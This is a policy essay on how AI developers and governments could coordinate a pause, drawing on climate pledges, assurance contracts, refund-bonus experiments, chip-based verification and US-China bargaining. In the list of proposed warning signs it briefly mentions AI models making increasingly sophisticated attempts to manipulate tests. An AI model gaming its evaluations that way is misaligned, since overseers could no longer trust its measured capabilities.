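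One large country's withdrawal can matter more than all these conditions. A year earlier, the UN had estimated that pledges would cut emissions by 10% by 2035. Its new estimate, without the conditional parts, is 6%. CNA attributes the change partly to the American withdrawal and partly to late pledges replacing the UN's assumptions about them. A government can also narrow the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve by abandoning its pledge. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that this gap appeared to narrow largely because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge.

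It is harder to say how often donors have met the conditions. According to the draft text from the November conference, developed countries mobilized more than their promised $100 billion a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024. But that goal is collective, so meeting it doesn't show whether any particular country received the support its own pledge called for. Total spending doesn't show this either. According to CNA, global climate finance averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, up 32% on the previous two years, but private investment in things like renewable power and household electric cars drove most of the increase.

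If a pledge states how much money the country needs and which emissions cut it would fund, both sides can see what the money paid for. Part of the money can also fund part of the cut, so neither side has to wait for the other to do everything. A pledge conditional only on "adequate support" has the same fault as the EU's condition of "comparable" efforts. The government that made it can always say the support was not enough, while donors can reply that they have spent more than ever.

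### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate agreements involve far more parties than an AI slowdown would. The UNFCCC (2024), the UN's climate secretariat, counted pledges representing 195 parties, while a pause among the leading AI developers might need four or five companies and two governments. In a group that small, one refusal can ruin the agreement, but each party can also see that its decision affects the others, whereas a small country that cuts its emissions can hardly expect to influence China.

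The harm from emissions also builds up gradually. UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, so a country that cuts its emissions late or by half still prevents some damage. Slowing AI development a little may also reduce the risk a little, but people who fear a sudden loss of control do not expect a second chance to tighten the limits. The Paris Agreement's five-year pledge cycle would also be too slow for companies whose leads over one another last months.

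Climate negotiators can measure emissions much better than anyone can measure the pace of AI development. Total emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion. That is too uncertain to tell whether the total fell from the year before, but researchers could still establish that fossil fuel emissions had risen by between 0.4% and 1.1%. Yet governments have had good evidence of one another's emissions for decades, and most of them still increased their own.

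## Assurance contracts and participation thresholds: how they work and what experiments show

The Kyoto and Paris agreements each took effect once enough countries had joined, and an assurance contract applies the same rule to companies or private citizens. The contract states what the signers will do, how many must sign, and by what date. Signing requires no immediate action. If enough parties have signed by the deadline, the contract binds them all at the same moment. Otherwise it lapses, and nobody has given anything up. No signer has to stop first, whereas two separate pledges of "I will if you will" leave open who does.

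### Two reasons for staying at home

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident gets 900 if everyone helps build it, and 950 if the others build it without him. If he works and the others don't, the dike is too low and he loses 100. If nobody works, he gets 0.

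Staying at home is better for him either way. If the others don't come, his work would be wasted, and if they do, he can benefit from the dike without helping to build it, which economists call free-riding. Tabarrok points out that even people who would never exploit their neighbors will stay at home if they doubt the neighbors will turn up.

Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. Nobody can now lose 100 by working in vain, but a selfish resident still stays at home, because he gets 950 if others do the work and only 900 if he joins them. If the mayor requires everyone to come, nobody can gain by staying at home, since each resident gets 900 if all of them come and 0 if anyone doesn't.

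Developers in an assurance game would rather stop together than race past rivals who had stopped, so the mayor's first announcement is enough for them. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need the second announcement.

In *The Limits of Government* (1991), the philosopher David Schmidtz proposed a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Klosko (1992), in a review of the book, calls it "in essence a money-back guarantee", since a signer has to pay only if all the others do.

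In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) let people choose how much to give. Suppose a streetlight costs 100 and is worth 70 to one neighbor and 50 to another. If they offer 60 and 40, neither can offer less without losing the light, so neither can free-ride. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that if offers are refunded when they fall short, and people play sensibly, neighbors will build the light whenever it is worth more to them together than it costs. But they assumed that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they called a very strong assumption. AI developers know much less about how their rivals value a pause.

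Tabarrok was less confident that people would end up cooperating. If a resident expects someone else to refuse, he loses nothing by refusing too. With 25 residents, there are more than 33 million combinations of choices in which no one would gain by changing only his own, and the dike is built in only one of them. If signing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, residents who expect someone else to refuse have a reason to refuse too, and the dike isn't built.

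Tabarrok's solution was to have a sponsor promise a bonus to everyone who signs, paid only if too few do. This gives pessimists a reason to sign, because they expect to collect the bonus. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives his example of someone who would pay $80 toward something worth $100 to him. That person gains $20 if the contract succeeds and the bonus if it fails. When every signature is necessary, signing is the best choice whatever the others do, and if everyone sees this, the sponsor never has to pay.

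### A contract among five developers

Suppose each of five developers would gain 10 from a successful pause, and each signer would lose 6 by pausing. If too few developers sign, the contract fails and signers lose nothing. The table shows what one developer gets, with and without a bonus of 1 for signers if the contract fails.

| Signatures needed | What the other four do | It signs | It stays out |
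|---|---|---|---|
| Five | All sign | 4 | 0 |
| Five | At least one refuses | 0, or 1 with the bonus | 0 |
| Four | All sign | 4 | 10 |
| Four | Exactly three sign | 4 | 0 |
| Four | Two or fewer sign | 0, or 1 with the bonus | 0 |

Without a contract, a developer that pauses gets 10 − 6 = 4 if enough others pause and −6 if they don't. If all five must pause, it should pause only if it thinks the chance that the other four will is above 60%. A contract that needs five signatures removes that requirement. With the bonus, signing is better whatever the others do, since the developer gets 4 if the other four sign and 1 if they don't, compared with 0 for not signing.

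The bonus matters more if signing has a small downside, such as lawyers' fees or an awkward conversation with investors. If signing lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2 and there is no bonus, the developer should sign only if it sees more than a 5% chance that all the others will. If it gives each of the other four a 40% chance of signing, the chance that all four do is under 3%, so it should not sign. A bonus of 1 more than offsets the 0.2 and makes signing worthwhile again.

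With a threshold of four, a developer that expects the other four to sign does better by staying out, because it gets 10 instead of 4. The contract still protects it from stopping alone, but no longer removes the incentive to continue while the others stop.

Suppose one of the five developers prefers racing whatever the others do. A contract that needs five signatures then fails, and the sponsor owes the other four their bonuses. A contract that needs four can still succeed, and the remaining developers have more reason to sign than before, because each knows that the fifth is staying out and that the pause will fail without its own signature.

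Requiring every developer to join removes free-riding but gives each one a veto. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, all five are willing only 59% of the time, while at least four are willing 92% of the time. The nuclear test ban treaty requires unanimity among 44 countries to take effect.

A lower threshold works only if the pause is still worth joining when a developer stays out. If a rival that kept racing would cut the value of the pause from 10 to 5, each signer would lose 1, and nobody should sign. People who think a lead of a few months could be decisive will therefore want a high threshold, even though it is less likely to be reached.

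### Holdouts, honest and otherwise

Klosko objected that a unanimity rule gives anyone who refuses "enormous strategic leverage". In the five-developer example, four of the developers would together gain 16 from a pause. The fifth could demand a large part of that in return for signing, even if it would also gain from pausing.

Schmidtz recognized that some people are "honest holdouts", who do not want what the others are buying at its price. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* quotes his worry that governments force them to pay for it anyway. But Klosko asked what would stop someone who does want it from pretending to be an honest holdout. Likewise, nobody can easily tell whether an AI company that refuses a joint pause thinks the danger is small or is bargaining.

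The economist Paul Samuelson described the same difficulty in 1954, writing that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much he wants something that everyone will share (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, 2026). Such bluffing gains a party less when the contract can succeed without that party, because the others can go ahead.

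Uncertainty about how much others value the good can also keep the bonus from working. Tabarrok considered a case in which each person's valuation is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With many people, the contract that earns its sponsor the most then succeeds only half the time. In his example with 100 people whose valuations are mostly close to the average, the contract succeeds more than 99% of the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, concludes that such contracts can seldom raise much money, because organizers find it hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

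### What happens when people try it

Refund bonuses have worked well in the laboratory. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) recruited 280 students and put them in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Students could see each pledge as it arrived, but they knew only their own value for the project, which ranged from 20 to 100 dollars. Every project was worth funding, because its total value to the group was at least 469 dollars.

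| What contributors got back if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Their money | 43.5% | 86 |
| Their money plus 20%, whenever they had pledged | 60.5% | 29 |
| Their money, plus 20% of what they had pledged in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

With refunds alone, more than half of the projects failed, although nobody could lose money by backing a failed project. Groups that started slowly rarely recovered, apparently because people took low early pledges as a sign that others were free-riding. When the bonus covered the full two minutes, contributors often waited until the last seconds, and some groups then just missed the target. With an early bonus, people pledged sooner and kept contributing after it expired. The difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance, but both clearly did better than refunds alone.

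In the first experiment of this kind, reported in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), Cason and Zubrickas also found that people mostly responded to the bonus as the theory predicted. In a later study, they found that bonuses raised the success rate when several projects competed for support, and that the gains exceeded the cost of the bonuses.

Refunds alone have had mixed results. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university. Promising a refund if the campaign missed its goal raised contributions by about 20%. Announcing that the university already had 67% of the money, instead of 10%, raised them nearly sixfold. Donors seem to have cared more about how close the campaign was to its goal than about getting their money back, which suggests that early signatures might matter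 more than the wording of the contract.

In the laboratory study *No Refund, No Problem*, automatic refunds made only a small difference, and almost all groups reached the threshold. However, contributions in that game earned a return even when a group missed the threshold. If a partial slowdown also makes AI somewhat safer, developers may need less protection against a failed agreement than the residents with their dike.

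The participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums (about $26 each in the 2021 study) or households making donations. None risked losing a business to a rival who refused. The results are good evidence that a bonus can help people who already have something to gain from cooperating, but weak evidence that it would change the mind of a company that wants to race.

### Letting each party name its own threshold

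Whoever writes an assurance contract has to guess how many signatures will satisfy everyone. In 2018 the economists Philipp Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler published a mechanism that instead lets each participant set their own threshold, in the form "I will contribute if at least this many of us do." The mechanism then finds the largest group whose members' conditions are all met, and those people contribute.

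If two developers each say they will stop provided both do, the mechanism selects the outcome in which both stop. In Reischmann and Oechssler's experiments, people contributed more often under this mechanism than when each decided whether to contribute without setting conditions.

Suppose there are five developers. One would pause if at least two pause in total, another if at least three do, and two more if at least four do. The fifth refuses to pause. The first four can pause together, because a group of four meets all their conditions.

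If one of those four will pause only if all five do, it drops out, because the fifth will never join. That leaves three, too few for the other developer that wanted four, so it drops out too. The remaining two are too few for the one that wanted three, and the last developer won't pause alone. One developer's demand for unanimity has therefore prevented a pause among four. A company that says it will stop only if everyone does may thus be blocking a smaller agreement without intending to.

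### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A known target makes cooperation much easier. In an experiment published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of ten to prevent an imaginary climate catastrophe by contributing up to 20 chips each. If a group gave too few, every player lost €15. Players could discuss targets and announce nonbinding pledges beforehand.

When players knew the group needed exactly 150 chips, most groups reached the target. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, they gave far too little and catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about the cost of the catastrophe did little harm.

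The difference comes from what a player gained by giving one more chip. If everyone else gave 15 chips toward a known target of 150, a player who gave only 14 would save at most €1 and lose €15. When the threshold was uncertain, an extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who gave it. Each chip also returned €0.05 to every player, so the giver gained €0.20 in total, but a player's later chips cost €1 each. The group as a whole gained €2 from each chip, so the players were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

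In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded again if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. This is not very reassuring for AI, because experts disagree widely about how capable a system must be before humans could lose control of it. An agreement to stop just short of the dangerous level would resemble the version of the game with a wide range, which groups lost.

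People drafting an assurance contract can avoid part of this problem because they choose how many signatures it needs. A threshold such as "four of these five companies" is clear even if nobody knows where the danger begins. But the drafters would also have to choose what the signers must stop, and some developers may doubt that the chosen limit is low enough to be worth the sacrifice.

### Why treaties often settle for less than everyone

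Most governments that write treaties set the participation threshold below full participation. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice explain why all countries, including some that do not intend to join, might agree to such a rule. In their model, countries first choose the minimum number of members, then decide whether to join, and finally decide how much to pollute. The result is a partial treaty with exactly the minimum number of members.

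In the example with five developers, each gets 4 if the contract needs all five. If it needs only four, the signers get 4 each and the one that stays out gets 10, for an average of 5.2. A developer that does not yet know whether it will be the outsider should therefore prefer the threshold of four. One that plans to stay out also wants a threshold high enough to keep the other four in the contract, because it hopes to profit from their pause.

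Tabarrok showed that even with a bonus, a contract that needs fewer than all the parties should end up with exactly the required number of signatures. But the contract doesn't determine which parties sign. If four of five must sign and each hopes to be the one that stays out, two or more may refuse, and the pause would fail.

Suppose they cannot coordinate, so each signs with the same probability. The only probability above zero at which none would gain by changing its mind is about 73%. At least four then sign 58% of the time. A bonus of 1 raises each one's probability of signing to about 75% and the contract's chance of success to about 64%.

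Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment with similar incentives. Property owners decided whether to accept an offer that took effect only if enough of them sold, and those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for willing sellers had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often the deal went through. The success rate can rise more than the number of sales because one more seller can be enough to complete the deal.

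### The popular-vote compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an assurance contract that has been open to US states since 2007 but still needs more members to take effect. 538 electors choose the US president, and most states give all of theirs to whoever wins that state, so a candidate can become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent. Member states would instead give their electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once they together have at least 270 electors, enough to decide the election.

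Maryland was the first state to join the compact, in April 2007. By April 2014 the members had 165 electoral votes, but the compact gained only 44 more over the next ten years. Maine's entry in April 2024 brought the total to 209, from 17 states and the District of Columbia, but the compact needs 270 to take effect and still has not reached that number.

The design has several strengths. No particular state has to join, so none has a veto. Members have already written their promise into state law, and anyone can add up the members' electoral votes. A state that joins early also loses nothing while it waits, because it keeps choosing its electors the old way until the compact takes effect.

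Free-riding isn't the obstacle either, since members with 270 electoral votes would decide the election whatever the other states did. The compact has stalled because the states most in favor have already joined. They mostly vote Democratic, while many Republican politicians think the present system serves their party better. A signing bonus would do little to change that, and more time may not change it either.

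Supporters can wait through several elections, because each one gives them another chance to use the compact. An AI pause that took as long to take effect would probably begin after the models it was meant to prevent existed. The compact has no expiry date, so its members never have to decide whether to lower the threshold or try something else. AI developers would need an early deadline, and a smaller agreement ready for the parties that had signed by then.

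### Binding signatures, a visible count and a sponsor

Tabarrok assumed that someone could enforce the contract. Without enforcement, a bonus can make matters worse. A developer that intends to race would sign a contract needing five signatures, because it would collect the bonus of 1 if anyone refused. If everyone signed, it could keep racing and overtake the four rivals that had paused.

Companies in the same country can sue one another, although American developers might first need the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for. No court can reliably compel governments to stop. Tabarrok accepts a similar limit in Cato Unbound, where he argues that private contracts might pay for bridges and harbors but concedes that fleets and armies "may require different institutions".

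Developers also need to see how many others have signed and know that each signature is real. A public count lets early signers encourage the rest, as the early pledges did in the crowdfunding experiment. But the count can also encourage everyone to wait, so the organizer might offer the bonus only to those who sign in the first month.

A sponsor has to be able to pay the bonus if the contract fails, and should keep it below what the signers would gain from success, or some may prefer failure. A commenter under *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, another LessWrong post, warns that people who don't care about the project might sign just for the bonus and then try to sabotage the contract.

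Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) show in *Signaling Quality* that offering a bonus can help investors recognize a good project, because a sponsor with a weak one would expect to pay out more often. If a foundation offered a bonus for a joint pause, developers would learn that a funder with money at stake expected enough of them to sign.

If investors' reactions made signing cost each developer $100 million, the bonus would have to exceed that to persuade a developer that expected the contract to fail. If the contract required five signatures and one developer refused, the sponsor would owe the other four more than $400 million in total. A government could afford that, and so could a few foundations, but the sponsor would have to set the money aside before anyone signed.

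## Conditions that AI developers and governments could meet

An assurance contract among AI developers would need a sponsor, an enforcer and an agreed list of signers, and nobody has provided any of these yet. Several proposals from 2026 are meant to work with less. They replace "if they stop" with a condition that somebody can observe or enforce, such as the number of signatures or the kind of chip in a data center.

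### One company stops first and resumes if nobody follows

In November 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a pause that one company could start alone. The company would announce that it had stopped capability research, meaning work to make its models more powerful. The pause could cover only frontier training runs or also the small experiments that lead up to them. The company would move the staff to product work and to alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. If this did not lead others to pause, it would resume training.

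The company writes its own definition of the pause to fit its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on one with competitors. Irving wants the company to offer to strengthen the definition over time, so that it becomes more compatible with what other developers do.

Irving was replying to Scott Alexander's essay against stopping unilaterally. The essay opposes the view that companies must stop with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", as quoted in thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Irving's company does have a plan for what happens if the race continues.

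Irving also argues that a conditional pledge can be harder to get than an unconditional one, even though a company willing to stop whatever its rivals do must also be willing to stop if they stop. The conditional pledge commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies, interpreted with game theory, and Irving says companies don't tend to act on evidence of that kind.

Suppose a rival says it has stopped, and a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. The developer watches for three months and sees no new model. It would see none 90% of the time if the rival had stopped, and 50% of the time if the rival were still training. The developer's confidence that the rival has stopped rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. That is still below the two-thirds it needs to stop in the assurance game from the background section, so it could keep its promise in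 good faith and never stop.

The halts of 2026 support Irving's point, because OpenAI and Anthropic acted on what they knew about their own systems rather than on what rivals were doing. Making a conditional promise is easier than pausing, as Hassabis showed at Davos, but Irving's point is about what a company has to do after it makes the promise.

His own plan also needs evidence about rivals, because the company has to decide whether any have followed, but it makes that decision after they have had something definite to copy. The company could also say in advance what would count as following, such as a halt by one of three named rivals, confirmed by outside evaluators before March 1.

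The usual objection to a lone halt is that it gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. A comment under the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes this argument and adds that such a halt is not credible without assurances. Rodriguez points out that every week a company waits, its rivals can win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Moving staff to product work partly answers these concerns, because the company can keep improving what it sells. The promise to resume also limits how far it can fall behind.

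However, a pause that a company can easily accept may be too small to matter. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses his group's model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Irving's narrower version would stop all frontier training, so it would probably do more. But if the small experiments continued, the pause might be more useful as a signal to rivals than for reducing the danger.

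### A pledge that researchers sign

Employees could stop capability work even if their managers would not. Under the employee pledge mentioned in the background section, signers would stop for at least K months once at least N people at each frontier developer had signed. They could take leave, or come to the office and work only on safety.

A website would publish the number of signers at each company, using labels such as "Org. A" to hide the companies' names. Signers could see when a stoppage was near and plan for it. The public could see how many researchers were willing to put their jobs at risk, which is more than an open letter reveals. Hiding company names would protect employees, but it would also make it harder for supporters to see where they needed more signatures. The organizers would also have to confirm where each signer worked, and the proposal includes no risk-free way to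 do this.

The proposal tentatively lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If any one of them fell short of N signatures, the stoppage would not go ahead, and some may never reach that number. xAI was missing from the July letter on pacing AI, and researchers at the Chinese companies might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses their job has 60 days to find a new sponsor.

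The organizers could need researchers from fewer companies if they shortened the stoppage. In the spring of 2026, one reader of the proposal compared the companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta's best model was five points behind the leader, and the leading score was rising by 13.6 points a year, so Meta was between four and five months behind. A three-month stoppage at the leading companies would end before Meta caught up, but a year-long one would need researchers at Meta, and probably xAI, to join.

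N is just as hard to choose. Only a small minority of employees signed the July letter, even though it did not ask them to stop work. If N is low enough for every company to reach, the stoppage may involve too few people to slow the work much.

The same reader also doubted that people were the main constraint on progress, which may depend more on chips and data. The proposal's author replied that companies still need their researchers, but conceded that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. Counting only the senior researchers who run the largest training projects could address both problems. Senior people signed the July letter at a higher rate, and a company would find them harder to replace.

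### Making a deal that China would accept

A government can stop all the developers in its territory at once, but China has reasons to refuse a joint slowdown even if it trusts the United States to keep its word. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while America was ahead. China is adding power plants much faster than the United States, so it would be agreeing to limits just as its advantages were growing. In December, International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI Before It Slips Beyond Human* (2026) reported that Chinese AI researchers objected to calls for a slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards.

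*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious thing to throttle is China's supply of advanced chips.

Washington could influence whether China accepts a deal to limit AI development, instead of guessing. Suppose China's leaders value the present race at 3 and a deal that keeps China second at 2, so they refuse the deal. If Washington can credibly threaten to slow China so much that racing would be worth only 1, they do better to accept. Washington could also raise the deal's value to 4, perhaps by letting Chinese developers catch up before equal limits applied to both countries.

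The threat of chip restrictions gives China a reason to accept a deal only if accepting it removes the threat. If Washington would restrict chips in any case, as Amodei wants, China gains little by signing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says the United States could bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely. Salib's approach would need controls strict enough to hurt China and a US government willing to relax them.

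The present controls on chip exports have gaps. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports a study of six models that four Chinese companies released openly in 2026. The study found numerical traces suggesting that the companies had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China. The same method was right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. These gaps make an American threat less believable, but they also leave Washington room to tighten the controls.

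The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* raises a different objection, that Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Throttling could help here too, if Washington could quickly restore the restrictions when China broke the deal.

Lifland wants the United States to start with a pause in AI research instead of a threat. The pause would begin as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. This resembles Irving's plan, applied to a country instead of a company, and it would give Beijing something to respond to. But the talks would have to succeed within months, before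 the United States lost its lead.

### Agreeing when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on when to brake instead of how fast to go. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks they need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. Her possible warning signs include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people
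- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

If there were signs that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before it arrived.

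The trigger would be something evaluators could look for inside each developer, as in Shah's version of a conditional pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for companies, calls for a developer to pause if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too. They resume only after putting adequate precautions in place.

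Each government would still need to know that the other was slowing AI development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and penalized heavily enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice. A large enough penalty could achieve this if cheating would bring only a commercial advantage, but perhaps no later penalty would be large enough to deter a government that expected to gain a decisive military lead. Inspectors would then have to discover the violation before it succeeded.

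Stopping early leaves more time to catch and respond to cheating. According to *AI breakout time*, existing models speed up the development of their successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. Suppose the earlier stage takes four months, the later one takes two, and inspectors need three months to detect a violation. If both countries stop at 80%, a country that cheats can reach the capability a month before inspectors detect it. If they stop at 60%, cheating takes six months, which leaves the other country three months to respond after detection.

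The main difficulty is that early warning signs are easy to dispute. Governments could argue about how far AI had sped up AI research, as researchers did over Anthropic's threshold. Wagman's proposal would need a numerical threshold for each sign and someone other than the developers to judge whether it had been met. Otherwise, it would have the same weakness as a promise to disarm when the world is safe enough.

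### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause," in which governments would stop the production of chips capable of training new frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. People could keep using approved models during the pause, which might last ten years.

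Under this plan, each government would eventually check what kind of chips the other has, rather than having to work out how the other uses them. A country that quit the agreement would also have to rebuild its stock of training chips before it could race far ahead. This would lower the payoff for racing alone, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

A few governments could control the supply of new chips. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* explains that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss.

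Large training runs are also hard to disguise. Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. Owners of such expensive equipment leave purchase and tax records that would help inspectors find it. This is a good reply to Anthropic's worry that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, at least while frontier runs remain this large.

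The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. If China refused, the other countries could slow it by withholding equipment, but Fithian says that forcing a superpower to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a time, which might make China interested in joining. He thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan.

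*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years to develop. Developers could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training easily, so designers would have to deliberately make the new chips bad at training.

Until then, inspectors would have to confirm that existing chips were not training new models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists standards they might have to meet, such as accounting for more than 95% of a chip's computation or wiping its memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no demonstration that met any of them. Fithian agrees that the tools need more time, but says they only have to detect cheating on an enormous scale.

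That scale may shrink as training becomes more efficient. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, at which training runs become too small for governments to catch. The table assumes that a run like Astra's takes 100,000 chips today and shows how many it would later need at two assumed rates of efficiency improvement.

| Years into the pause | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency improves by half every year |
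|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 29,600 |
| 5 | 410 | 13,200 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,700 |

The study of Chinese models estimated that two of them each needed thousands of restricted Blackwell chips for two or three months. If inspectors could miss a cluster of about 4,000 chips, the pause would reach its breakdown point after about three years in the faster case and eight in the slower one. China's government had little reason to look for those chips, but under a joint agreement it would have promised to help find them. A model well beyond Astra would also need more chips than the table shows.

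Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers could run fewer experiments. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that inspectors can check only the chips they monitor, so a country could continue research on better training methods in secret data centers. Eichengreen and his colleagues' estimate of a decade or more depends partly on the pace of these improvements. A shorter agreement, with a review every two years, would let governments adjust its limits as training runs became smaller.

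### Fewer developers, a slower pace or a fixed term

Governments and companies can more easily arrange a pause that covers only frontier developers, but it can last only as long as those developers' lead over the rest. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lead would allow a longer American pause than a six-month one, but not the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

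The US government could arrange a short pause among American developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running models for outside users. Inspectors could then check how much computing power went to customers, without deciding which research was dangerous. The group intends the ban as a stopgap until limits that allow some training are ready.

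A slowdown might be easier to accept than a halt. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* observes that major arms-control agreements worked through ceilings, timetables and phased reductions, and that a slowdown would be less of a commercial shock than a halt. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to a pause. If he is right, a promise to improve models at half the previous speed would be nearly impossible to check.

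Inspectors could instead measure the computing power that goes into research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for deciding which uses of computing power count as capability work. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work than let a company relabel research to escape the limit. The simplest rule would count all of an AI company's computing, but they want to leave room for safety research and outside access to models. Irving's company could use such a definition too, since staff moved to product work might otherwise build a coding assistant that sped up AI research.

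Amodei's proposed waiting periods for new models would also slow AI development. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout. These modeled estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the 14-day wait could slow development more than the six-week delay to pretraining, even though the delay looked like the larger sacrifice.

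A fixed term makes a pause easier to accept because nobody has to promise to stop forever. But the term has to be long enough to affect the work. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a 45-day stop order under Anthropic's draft federal law would probably last less than half as long as Astra's training run, and that the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

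AI development may also make up some of the lost progress after a temporary pause, especially if companies keep buying training chips during it. The hardwired pause would limit this by stopping production of those chips, which would also address Hassabis's earlier worry that hardware would keep improving during a moratorium.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, favors slowing down now until the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down later are in place. Governments could make this goal specific by testing whether inspectors can find a training run deliberately hidden at each leading company, and letting training return to full speed once they do. Developers could help meet that condition sooner by helping to build the inspection tools, and everyone would know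 which companies, if any, refused to take part in the test.
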